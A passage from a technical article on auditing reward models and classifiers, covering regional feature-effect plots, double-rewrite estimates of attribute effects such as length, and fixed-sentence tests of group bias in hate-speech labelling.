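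In a simulation with four features, the first two interacted, the third was nearly a copy of the second, and the fourth was irrelevant. With the PINT filter, GADGET split only on the first two. Without it, GADGET also split on the third and, in some cases, the fourth. When no feature had any effect, PINT flagged each one in about 5% of 1,000 runs, as intended. The researchers warn that this rate can be higher when features are strongly dependent on each other.

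The PINT filter can also exclude useful features. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, PINT detected no interactions involving temperature, but allowing splits on temperature anyway reduced the heterogeneity for the hour of the day by a further 15%. PINT also needs the training data and at least 100 extra training runs, which is a practical problem for reward models.

### The COMPAS example

Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to data on 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the data to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The researchers trained their own model to predict whether COMPAS scored a defendant as high or low risk, since they did not have access to COMPAS itself. The model's inputs were age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony, ethnicity and gender.

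The average plots showed slightly higher predicted risk for African-American defendants than for Caucasian ones, and for women than for men, but the individual curves varied widely. GADGET split the defendants first by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. The resulting four regions removed 86% of the total heterogeneity.

The differences by ethnicity and gender were small for younger defendants with many prior crimes and older defendants with few. They were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. Averaging across these groups made the differences look minor for everyone.

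Unlike the flat average in the simulation, the average plot here did show a gap between ethnic groups, but it understated the gap for some defendants. The researchers say only that the model may have learned a bias. The example cannot establish whether it did, because a gap in predictions does not show which predictions are wrong. But an auditor can use the example to decide which defendants' predictions to compare with actual outcomes first. The average plot understated the gap by accident, but someone can also make such a plot look neutral on purpose.

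### Curves through inputs that never occur

When features are correlated, both kinds of curve can pass through inputs that never occur. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates the problem with two nearly equal inputs. To compute the average curve at $x_1 = 0.3$, the method pairs 0.3 with every observed value of $x_2$, including values near 0 and 1, even though no real example has such a combination. A flexible model can give almost any output for these inputs because its training data did not cover them.

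Goldstein and colleagues mark each example's actual feature value with a dot on its curve, which can reveal such inputs. In one of their simulations, two inputs were never both positive. The fitted model's curves still rose steeply where both would be positive, but none had a dot there, which showed that the rise was extrapolation. The same check qualified the wine result, because the curves for the weaker wines turned upwards at high pH, where the data contained no such wines.

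Researchers disagree about how much this matters for finding regions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* uses individual curves for this purpose despite the problem, and argues that even biased curves show higher heterogeneity when there is a real interaction. *REPID* also proves that correlation between the feature of interest and the others does not affect its splits.

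Tests of GADGET show a limit to this reassurance. In a simulation where the correct split was on $x_3$, Herbinger and colleagues increased the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ in steps. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every method chose $x_3$ first in all 30 runs. At 0.9, with a neural network, GADGET chose it in only 70% of runs when it used individual curves. The proof in *REPID* concerns the splitting formula, but the neural network's outputs for unrealistic inputs had become unreliable. The curves still showed an interaction, but they could lead GADGET to split on the wrong feature. The network's prediction error was no higher than at lower correlations, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

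### Accumulated local effects

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), makes only small changes to each example. For response length, an auditor would divide the range into intervals, such as 100 to 150 words and 150 to 200 words. The auditor then takes the responses that already have between 100 and 150 words, scores each one at both ends of the interval, and averages the differences. After doing the same for the other intervals, the auditor adds up the averages from left to right:

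$$\text{ALE}(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(s)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in B_k} \big[f(z_k, c_i) - f(z_{k-1}, c_i)\big].$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of $n_k$ examples in interval $k$, which runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, and $k(s)$ is the interval that contains $s$. Adding a constant then gives the curve a mean of zero.

Accumulated local effects moves each example only within its own interval, so it avoids most unrealistic inputs. It also needs only two scores per example, rather than one for every grid value. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* recommends it when inputs are strongly correlated, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against average curves then. In the GADGET simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the version using accumulated local effects chose the correct feature in all 30 runs.

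Different examples supply different parts of the accumulated curve, which can make the curve hard to interpret. Suppose an audit contains answers to sums and explanations. The answers to sums are 50 to 150 words long and lose 0.5 points for every 50 words added. The explanations are 150 to 250 words long and gain 0.5 points for every 50 words added. The accumulated curve falls by 1 point up to 150 words and then rises by 1 point. It appears to show that medium-length responses score worst, but no single response's score falls and then rises as the response gets longer.

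The method also still averages effects, so it can hide opposing ones just as an average curve does. It gives a flat line for $X_2$ on the function of Goldstein and colleagues. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the standard deviation of the local effects to the plot. In that plot, $X_2$ has an average slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, which shows that the slopes differ.

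RHALE also chooses the intervals automatically. Narrow intervals leave very few examples for each estimate, while wide ones make a change in the average slope within an interval look like a difference between examples. The algorithm searches for intervals that balance these errors and uses wide ones where the slope is nearly constant. For $X_2$, it chose one interval for the whole range. Dividing 100 points into 20 equal intervals instead gave large errors in both the mean and the standard deviation.

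RHALE, however, gives $X_3$ an average effect and a standard deviation of zero. Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that $X_3$ is not related to the output, because they count the interaction as part of the effect of $X_2$. But moving $X_3$ across zero changes the output by up to 10 points, and the individual curves of Goldstein and colleagues show these jumps. RHALE does not detect them because it uses the slope at each observed point, and a step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the step. For the same reason, it could show no effect for a safety classifier whose score jumps from zero to one.

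The researchers also note that the standard deviation measures how much the local effects differ but does not identify the kind of difference. RHALE also plots the distribution of slopes within each interval, but unlike individual curves, these distributions do not show whether an example with a steep slope in one interval also has one in the next. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) derives importance scores that include interactions of every order, but like the H-statistic, these scores do not identify the examples that respond differently.

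Whether an auditor should avoid unrealistic inputs depends on how developers will use the scorer. *RHALE* includes a simulation with two nearly equal inputs and an output that rises, falls and then stays at zero as their sum increases. The individual curves vary in shape, but the RHALE method reports no heterogeneity. The paper treats this result as correct, which it is for data in which the inputs move together, but the function responds differently when only one input changes. If developers train a chatbot to maximise a reward model's score, the chatbot may start to write responses unlike any in the audit data, and the scorer's behaviour on those responses would then matter.

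### False regions and held-out examples

A search that tries many splits will usually find one that seems to work, even if none of the candidate features matters. With 500 examples and ten numeric features, there can be almost 5,000 first splits to try. *Regional Explanations* (2026) groups inputs by the features that matter for them, and describes choosing the regions as a key challenge. The problem is becoming more important as researchers apply regional methods more widely. *GRANITE* (2026), for example, extends them to feature-based explanations in general.

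The 100 prompts in the previous section illustrate the size of the problem. Their length slopes had a standard deviation of 0.61 points per 100 tokens. Suppose the auditor has recorded 200 yes-or-no properties, each true of half the prompts and unrelated to their slopes. For each property, the difference in mean slope between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.12. The largest of the 200 differences will typically be about 2.9 standard errors, or 0.35 points. Splitting the prompts by that property would seem to reveal two groups that respond differently to length, and would reduce the heterogeneity by about 8%, but the expected difference on new prompts is zero.

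The individual curves in this example are real, because a scorer that always gives the same text the same score has no measurement noise. Length does affect scores differently from prompt to prompt, but the explanation for this difference is false. Noise in the training data is a separate issue, since an audit should still report the interactions that a scorer has learned from it.

Several methods include some protection. Britton compared VINE's rules with rules fitted to random clusters, to check that the algorithm was not finding nonsensical explanations for arbitrary groups. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a visual test in which a viewer tries to pick out the real plot from 19 others, which come from models trained on artificial data without the interaction. If the viewer succeeds, the result is significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial described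 earlier but much harder for the wine data, so the evidence that pH interacts with the other properties of wine is modest. Like PINT, this test requires retraining the model many times.

The Python package *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) uses another criterion. It keeps a split only if the curves then reproduce at least one percentage point more of the variance in the model's output. In a model of bicycle rentals, one average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance. Splitting the curve for the hour of the day and then the curve for temperature raised this to 90.2%. Splits for two other features would each have helped on their own, but the package rejected them because the split for the hour had already captured the same interactions.

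In a July 2026 comparison by its developers, Effector supported more kinds of average and regional curve than any other library. It computes all the scores it needs at the start, so its search for regions makes no further calls to the model. This would suit a large reward model, for which scoring takes the most computation. But the criterion does not fully prevent chance findings, because a search can still pick a split that improves the fit only on the examples at hand.

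An auditor should therefore confirm each region on examples that played no part in the search:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two sets, keeping all versions of a response to the same prompt together.
2. Search for a rule in the first set, and write it down.
3. Apply the rule unchanged to the second set, and draw the average curve of each group.
4. Check whether the curves still differ in the same way, and by how much the rule reduces the heterogeneity.

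In the example with 200 irrelevant properties, the difference of 0.35 points would tend to disappear in the second set. A rule that correctly separated the 60 prompts from the 40 would keep its difference of 1.25 points.

Held-out examples matter less for drawing an average curve. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) compared curves computed on a model's training data with those computed on separate data. Using the training data caused negligible bias, even when the model overfitted, and the larger sample made the curves more precise. But computing these curves did not involve searching for the most striking subgroup, so the result does not show that held-out data is unnecessary for regions.

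A confirmed region applies only to the model the auditor examined. Herbinger and colleagues note that models trained on the same task can learn different effects, so the regions may differ too. After a developer retrains a reward model, the auditor has to retest the rules.

### Moving from tables to text

Herbinger and colleagues' analysis of a spam filter is the closest of these tests to a safety classifier. The data describe 4,601 emails by 57 simple text features, such as how often certain words appear. They removed features with little heterogeneity, which left 30, and used PINT to reduce these to 12. GADGET then found five regions, which removed 67% of the heterogeneity for the 12 features.

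The spam filter takes a row of 57 numbers as input, rather than the text of an email, and the curves show how its output changes when one of those numbers changes. A researcher can increase a word's frequency in the table without deciding where the word would go in the email or which other words to remove. *VINE* leaves text out of its review of methods because a feature means something very different in text, and Effector accepts only tabular models.

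Changing one cell in a table leaves the other columns the same, so curves of different shapes must come from an interaction in the model. With text, a rewrite meant to add length usually changes other things too, and may change them more for some prompts than others. The curves could then differ in shape even if length had the same effect on the score for every prompt.

Naming the subgroup is also harder for prompts than for tables. REPID and GADGET can split only on recorded features. If a classifier reacts to slang differently when a sentence mentions a religion, the search will find that rule only if the data include a column for religion or something closely related to it. A table already has columns, but for prompts the auditor has to decide which properties to label. If the auditor overlooks a relevant property, the available rules may be unable to explain some of the differences.

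The simulations may also make the search look easier than it would be for text. In most of them, a feature's effect switches when another feature crosses a threshold, which is the kind of rule these algorithms look for. When the interaction was instead a product of two features, GADGET typically needed four regions to approximate it with individual curves, and about 18% of the heterogeneity for one of the features remained. Herbinger and colleagues say their method works well if the interactions are not too local, meaning that the examples fall into groups that behave alike. Only tests on language scorers can establish whether prompts form such groups.

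## Experiments that rewrite responses and rescore them with reward models

An auditor cannot change only a response's length or tone, because the new words may also add a fact or make the answer sound more formal. Ideally, the auditor would compare the response with a version that differs only in length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls such counterfactuals intractable to generate, and approximates them by prompting a language model to rewrite the response, changing one attribute and as little else as possible.

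The rewrite may still change something other than the feature under study. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of a text's effect can be badly biased, because the same words carry both the feature and other properties that influence the outcome.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o made many off-target changes when rewriting responses for reward models. It corrected typos in nearly every rewrite, whatever the instruction. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it, so the researchers added an instruction not to. Some attributes also made no sense for some texts. After GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".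 In another case, the dataset labelled a response containing only the words "Horse racing" as helpful, while the supposedly less helpful version was a full-sentence definition of the sport.

### The averages that RATE estimates

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, measures how much an attribute changes the reward on average. It treats the attribute as something a response either has or lacks, such as being long. Let $Y(1)$ be the version of a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the version without it. The average treatment effect is

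$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all responses in the audit.

Reber and colleagues also estimate this average separately for responses that already have the attribute (the effect on the treated) and for those that don't (the effect on the untreated). For length, the first is how much reward long responses get from being long, and the second is how much short responses would gain from being longer. The overall effect is the mean of the two, weighted by group size. In a hypothetical example, if length adds 0.1 points to the reward of each of 70 long responses and would add 0.8 points to each of 30 short ones, the overall effect is 0.31. A developer who worries that a chatbot will learn to pad short answers needs the second figure, 0.8. The researchers found that the three averages can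 differ substantially for the same reward model.

The naive alternative is to subtract the mean reward of the short responses from that of the long ones, but this difference also includes the effects of other features that correlate with length.

### Why RATE rewrites each response twice

Comparing a rewritten response with the original can be misleading, because the rewrite may change more than the feature being tested. Reber and colleagues give an example that tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward model score, which it presumably does not. One review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

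The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it started with a vowel again. This third version also scored −5.6. The two rewrites differ in their first letter but both have correct spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of zero.

RATE does this for every response. Write $y_i'$ for the rewrite and $y_i''$ for the rewrite of the rewrite, which has the original value of the attribute again. The estimated effect for response $i$ is

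$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r(x_i, y_i'') - r(x_i, y_i') & \text{if the original has the attribute,}\\ r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i'') & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The original response's own score never enters the formula. Averaging $\delta_i$ over a group gives the estimate for that group.

With a single rewrite, the direction of the error depends on whether the original was short or long. Suppose rewriting improves the grammar and so adds $p$ points to the score. The estimated effect of length is then $p$ points too high when a short original is lengthened, and $p$ points too low when a long original is shortened. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are the same size and gain equally from rewriting.

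### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased under two assumptions. One is that off-target changes follow the same distribution in both directions. For example, GPT-4o must be just as likely to fix typos when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one.

The second is that the reward splits into two parts:

$$r = a(x, w, z) + b(x, \xi).$$

Here $w$ is the attribute, $z$ stands for properties that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ stands for those it might change, such as grammar. Under the first assumption, $b$ has the same expected value for both rewrites, so it cancels on average, leaving $a(x,1,z) - a(x,0,z)$, the true effect for that response. The assumptions are sufficient for the method to work, but may not be necessary.

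The argument holds for each response separately, so an auditor can use $\delta_i$ as an unbiased but noisy estimate of one response's effect. The effect can also vary with the prompt and the topic, because $x$ and $z$ appear in the same term as $w$. For example, a reward model can give higher scores to long explanations and to short answers to arithmetic problems without violating the assumptions.

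The second assumption excludes interactions between the attribute and anything else the rewriter changes. For example, a hypothetical reward model might give a long response 1 extra point if it contains typos and no extra points if it doesn't. If half the responses contain typos, the true average effect of length is 0.5. But if the rewriter corrects every typo, RATE compares only texts without typos and estimates an effect of zero. An auditor testing whether length interacts with spelling, formatting or tone therefore has to deliberately vary both length and the other feature.

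### Tests with a known answer

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. They increased the share of misspelt words in steps and scored the reviews with the public reward model FsfairX. The true effect of the first letter on the score should stay near zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

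A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which estimates how likely a review is to be positive. The researchers expected length to have almost no effect on its output. They drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews with increasingly strong correlations between length and sentiment. In the first sample, half the positive reviews were long, and by the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose strongly with this correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while RATE's stayed stable.

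The second test does not show whether length affects individual reviews. Every sample contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so equal and opposite effects on the two kinds would also have averaged to zero.

A third test used responses that people had rated for helpfulness. The researchers expected helpfulness to raise the reward, and they progressively increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate grew as the correlation increased, while RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant.

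### Length effects in public reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to several leading public reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including a bias towards length. The RATE estimates show a smaller improvement on length than the naive estimates do, and they suggest that the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

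These results are averages, so an auditor who wants to check for opposing preferences on different prompts needs the individual differences $\delta_i$.

### Individual differences behind the average

Each $\delta_i$ is the change between the two points of an individual curve. Reber and colleagues report averages of these differences, but their appendix also gives scores for small random samples of responses. The table covers eight answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for lay readers. It shows the reward model ArmoRM's score for the longer version of each answer minus its score for the shorter one, multiplied by 1,000.

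| Topic of the answer | Original | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooter games | Short | +37.9 | +7.3 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | +39.7 | +10.3 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | +7.6 | −7.5 |
| Aluminium foil in the sun | Short | +16.8 | −8.7 |
| Differences in gravity | Long | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| The website Digg | Long | +23.8 | −3.4 |
| Industrialisation and communism | Short | +21.9 | +7.5 |
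| Bombing a hurricane | Long | +0.9 | +5.4 |
| Mean | | +18.8 | +2.0 |

With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons. With two, it scores higher in five and lower in three, and the mean score difference falls by almost 90%. The two-rewrite differences have a standard deviation of 7.4, more than three times their mean. Eight answers are too few to tell whether the average effect differs from zero.

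For the four short originals, much of the apparent length effect persisted after GPT-4o lengthened the answers and then shortened them again. They scored 0.014 to 0.031 higher than they had at the start. Either the rewriting improved something other than length, or the answers ended up longer than they began.

The appendix gives the full text of another answer, which explains why shaking your limbs feels good after a stretch. The original has about 70 words and scored 0.113, and the longer version has almost 120 words and scored 0.127. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version to about 55 words, and the score rose to 0.138. Length therefore seems to raise the score when the original is compared with the longer version, but to lower it in RATE's comparison, which uses the two rewrites.

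Part of the last increase may not be due to length. The original contained a leftover placeholder for a web link, which the longer version kept and the final version dropped, so only the shortening step made an off-target change. The first assumption allows off-target changes in individual cases as long as they are equally common in both directions. If shortening removes such clutter more often than lengthening does, the average is biased too.

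The edits also vary in size because the researchers asked only for a "longer" or "shorter" answer. In this case, GPT-4o added about 45 words and then removed about 60. Two responses can therefore have the same slope per word but different values of $\delta_i$. To compare responses, an auditor should divide each $\delta_i$ by the difference in word count between the two versions.

### Counting how often the reward rises

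In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewrite but counted how often each version scored higher. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, using 100 queries for each. Four reward models scored the pairs, and language models also judged them. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases and the version with a list in 89.5%.

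The count for length implies that adding words did not raise the score in about 40% of cases, similar to the constructed example in which 60 prompts favour length and 40 do not. But some of these cases may come from random differences between rewrites, because a reward model that ignored length would still score the longer version higher about half the time. The count also treats a difference of 0.01 points the same as one of 3 points.

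Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed the pairs to people and took the majority view of three raters. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. For list formatting, they disagreed on only about 15%, so the raters largely shared the models' strong preference for lists.

The results for agreement with the user show how matching averages can hide disagreement. The reward models preferred the more flattering response about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on a substantial share of individual pairs. For example, if a reward model and the raters each prefer the more flattering response in half the pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none.

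The importance of a feature can also vary between datasets. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used lengthening and shortening rewrites to find the direction in a reward model's internal state that corresponds to length, and did the same for other attributes. Unlike RATE, it handled off-target changes by training a separate component to absorb whatever the rewrites had in common. The ranking of attributes by their influence on the scores depended on both the dataset and the reward model. An average effect measured on one audit distribution may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on another.

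### Explanations for a single pair of responses

RATE requires the auditor to choose the attribute in advance. RewardExplainer, a method by He and colleagues, instead starts with two responses to one prompt and generates possible reasons why one scored higher, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". The researchers test each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one.

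They trained a language model to write these explanations, first on examples from GPT-4o and then on the results of such tests. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. In the best setting for FsfairX, adding the behaviour raised the reward in 65% of cases, removing it lowered the reward in 59%, and both edits worked in 48%. The best results for two other reward models were 45% and 41%. GPT-4o without the extra training reached 36% on FsfairX. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, both edits would work for at most about a quarter of the explanations.

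By these rates, about 17% of the explanations for FsfairX passed only when the researchers added the behaviour, and 10% passed only when they removed it. This pattern is consistent with an interaction, because the two edits apply to different responses and the behaviour's effect may depend on the rest of the text. Failed edits could also produce it.

Every test compares a rewrite with the original, so the problem with single rewrites applies here too. Testing in both directions gives some protection, because if the rewriter improves every text, it will help an explanation pass the first test but make the second harder to pass. The criterion is also lenient because it counts any change in the right direction as a success, however small.

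He and colleagues had two language models rate the rewrites from 50 pairs for precision. The average scores were above 9 out of 10, although one of the models had also written the rewrites. In one published example, a precise edit still changed more than the intended feature. The prompt was a question about why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response confusingly implied that they have wings. To make the response answer directly, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose by 2.7 points. But the new sentence also supplied the correct answer, which the original had muddled. Removing the direct opening from the other response left it correct and lowered its reward by only 1.3 points.

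The researchers also combined explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One is for plain answers with little unnecessary commentary. Another is an occasional preference for added explanation, even when it contributes little new information. Both could be true on different prompts, but the list does not show which prompts each applies to.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, rewrite pairs of responses along 15 predefined attributes and check whether the reward model still prefers the same response. A rewrite that reverses the preference is a counterfactual explanation, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual explanation. The results for a single pair show which attributes matter for that pair. Across many pairs, the share of rewrites that reverse the preference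 measures the reward model's global sensitivity to each attribute. The attribute that matters most overall may be unimportant for a particular pair.

Like a count of threshold crossings, the reversal rate depends on the starting scores as well as on how much the rewrite changes them. Suppose a rewrite lowers the preferred response's reward by 1 point. This reverses the preference if the response led by 0.2 points, but not if it led by 3. An attribute can therefore seem more important on one dataset because the rewards within each pair are closer together. An auditor who also records the change in reward can separate the model's sensitivity to the attribute from the effect of the original lead.

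### A constructed audit with full curves

Scoring two versions of each response cannot show whether the reward keeps rising with a feature or peaks and then falls. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a hypothetical reward that depends on the squared distance from an ideal level of conciseness, with a different ideal for summaries than for creative writing. If the reward for one response peaks at 250 words and falls equally on both sides, versions with 100 and 400 words get the same score, and comparing them would show no effect of length.

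The following design is a constructed example of how an auditor could draw full curves for length:

1. Collect 200 prompts with one response each, and record properties such as the type of request.
2. Have a language model write a clean base version of each response, so that corrections to spelling and grammar affect every point on the curve.
3. From each base version, request versions of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words that state the same facts. Generate four independent rewrites at each length.
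4. Count the words, and check each version for changes in facts, formatting and tone. Replace the versions that fail.
5. Score all versions. The mean scores at the four lengths form the individual curve for that response.
6. Fit a slope to each curve, and use the differences among the repeated rewrites to estimate the slope's standard error.

This takes 3,200 rewrites plus the base versions. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, and at that rate the rewrites would cost about $4. Checking them would probably take more effort than producing them.

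The instruction to keep the same facts is a choice about what "length" means. Without it, the audit would measure the effect of longer answers that may also contain more information. Either effect is reasonable to measure, but the results can differ.

### Subtracting the noise from the spread of slopes

Repeated rewrites matter because random differences in wording make the slopes look more varied than they are. Suppose the 200 slopes have a standard deviation of 0.6 points per 100 words, and each slope has a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are independent of the true slopes, the variances add up:

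$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{noise variance}.$$

The remaining standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2 - 0.5^2} = \sqrt{0.11} \approx 0.33.$$

Noise accounts for about 70% of the observed variance in this example. If the standard errors differ between prompts, the auditor should subtract the mean of their squares. The result can be negative, in which case the audit has found no evidence of heterogeneity.

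The correction lowers the share of prompts for which longer responses seem to score lower. If the slopes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3, about 31% of the observed slopes are negative, compared with about 18% after correcting the standard deviation.

The correction applies to the spread across prompts, but the individual slopes remain noisy. Only 31% of the observed variance reflects true differences between prompts, so a prompt whose slope is 1.2 points above the mean has an expected true slope about 0.37 points above it. An auditor choosing the most extreme prompts for closer study should first repeat the rewrites for those prompts. Because the rest of the variance is noise, even a perfect rule for dividing the prompts into regions could remove only about 31% of the total.

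The estimate of 0.33 is uncertain. With 200 prompts and accurate standard errors, a rough 95% range for the true standard deviation is 0.2 to 0.4. With 50 prompts, the range would include zero. Using four times as many rewrites per prompt would also help, because it would halve each slope's standard error to 0.25. The observed standard deviation would then fall to about 0.42, much closer to the true value.

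A slope gives only a curve's general direction, so it would not show the peak at 250 words in the response whose reward rises and then falls. To detect such differences, the auditor should also plot the curves and compute the heterogeneity $V$. Noise also inflates $V$, and the auditor can use the repeated rewrites to estimate by how much.

Repeating the rewrites does not reveal unintended changes that the rewriter makes every time. Suppose the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer about code, but not when it lengthens other answers. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, the slopes for code will be steeper even if length has the same effect everywhere. The standard errors will not reflect this, because every lengthened code answer contains the same change. The auditor can repeat the audit with a different language model as the rewriter,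 or add bullet points to the short versions too. If the slopes for code then match the others, the original difference came from the formatting.

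## Experiments that change one term in a fixed sentence

Rewriting a response to change its length or tone usually changes other things as well, but an auditor can test how a scorer reacts to a social group by changing a single term. The auditor writes a sentence with a gap, such as "I work with several ___", fills the gap with one group after another, and scores each version. Since the other words stay the same, any difference between the scores comes from the term or from how the scorer combines it with the rest of the sentence.

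The scores for one sentence form an individual curve, with groups instead of lengths on the horizontal axis. The groups have no natural order, so only the differences between the points matter. The average curve shows each group's mean score over all sentences, and opposite effects can cancel in it, as they can for length.

### Early evidence on identity terms and dialect

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier can learn to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse if the term appears disproportionately often in abusive training examples, and they proposed tests with synthetic sentences. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces this work and the studies of dialect that followed. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The same year,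 Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

The studies of Twitter dialect and drag queens compared texts by different people, so the texts could differ in content as well as in dialect or identity. Changing one term in a fixed sentence avoids this problem. Röttger and colleagues used fixed sentences on a larger scale in HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases from 2021. They found that classifiers based on the language model BERT made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

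### Excess error within a template

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck to test four current general-purpose language models. They prompted the models to label hate speech; none was a classifier trained for the task. Each model returned a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason.

The study uses 421 templates that HateCheck fills with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not, whichever group fills the gap. Let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if a model mislabels template $t$ for group $g$, and 0 otherwise. The excess error of group $g$ over a set of templates $T$ is

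$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big).$$

For each template, the formula subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the error for group $g$. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it mentions women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts 1/6 from the sum for every other group. If the model misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing, so sentences that are difficult for the model whichever group they mention do not affect the result.

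Excess error is the average of centred curves, multiplied by 7/6 because the formula subtracts the mean of the other six groups instead of all seven. The seven values therefore add up to zero, so a high value for one group lowers the others.

### Missed statements about women

The table shows the results for hateful templates. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on non-hateful sentences, across all of HateCheck.

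| Model | Balanced accuracy | Templates whose label changed with the group | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the gap for women. MiniMax has the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap, while DeepSeek has the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.8%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. But those 32 misses are 1.4% of the 2,275 hateful sentences in the test, so they hardly lower Hy4's overall accuracy.

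The 8.3-point excess is an average over very different templates. Hy4 gave all seven versions the same label in almost 90% of the hateful templates. In most of the other 34, it missed the version about women. It missed the version about immigrants in 15 of the 34, so it missed both in at least 11. Changing the group can also move the score without crossing the threshold, so the share of changed labels may understate how often the group matters.

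Random error is unlikely to explain the gap. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses involved altered spellings, and the model tended to miss a statement and its misspelt version together, with a correlation of 0.55 between its results on such pairs. This correlation also means the templates are not independent evidence. Wang and Song calculated the intervals by resampling templates one at a time, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

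### What the models' stated reasons can prove

Wang and Song also compared the reasons the model Hy4 gave for its labels on different versions of one template. It labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as non-hateful and described it as personal dislike of a specific person. It labelled the version about trans people as hateful and described it as aversion to a group.

When DeepSeek, GLM or Hy4 missed a statement about women, a phrase search found that 56% to 73% of the model's reasons contained wording to the effect that the statement was personal or did not target a group. When the model correctly labelled other versions of the same templates, at most 7% of its reasons contained such wording, and 69% to 85% mentioned protected status. Both halves of this contrast appeared in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

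The comparison shows that the models justify their labels inconsistently, which matters because a human moderator may rely on the reasons. It does not show what caused the labels. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so the models probably wrote a reason to fit a label they had already chosen. A reason for calling an insult non-hateful has to deny something, so some contrast would appear even if the stated rule had not affected the label.

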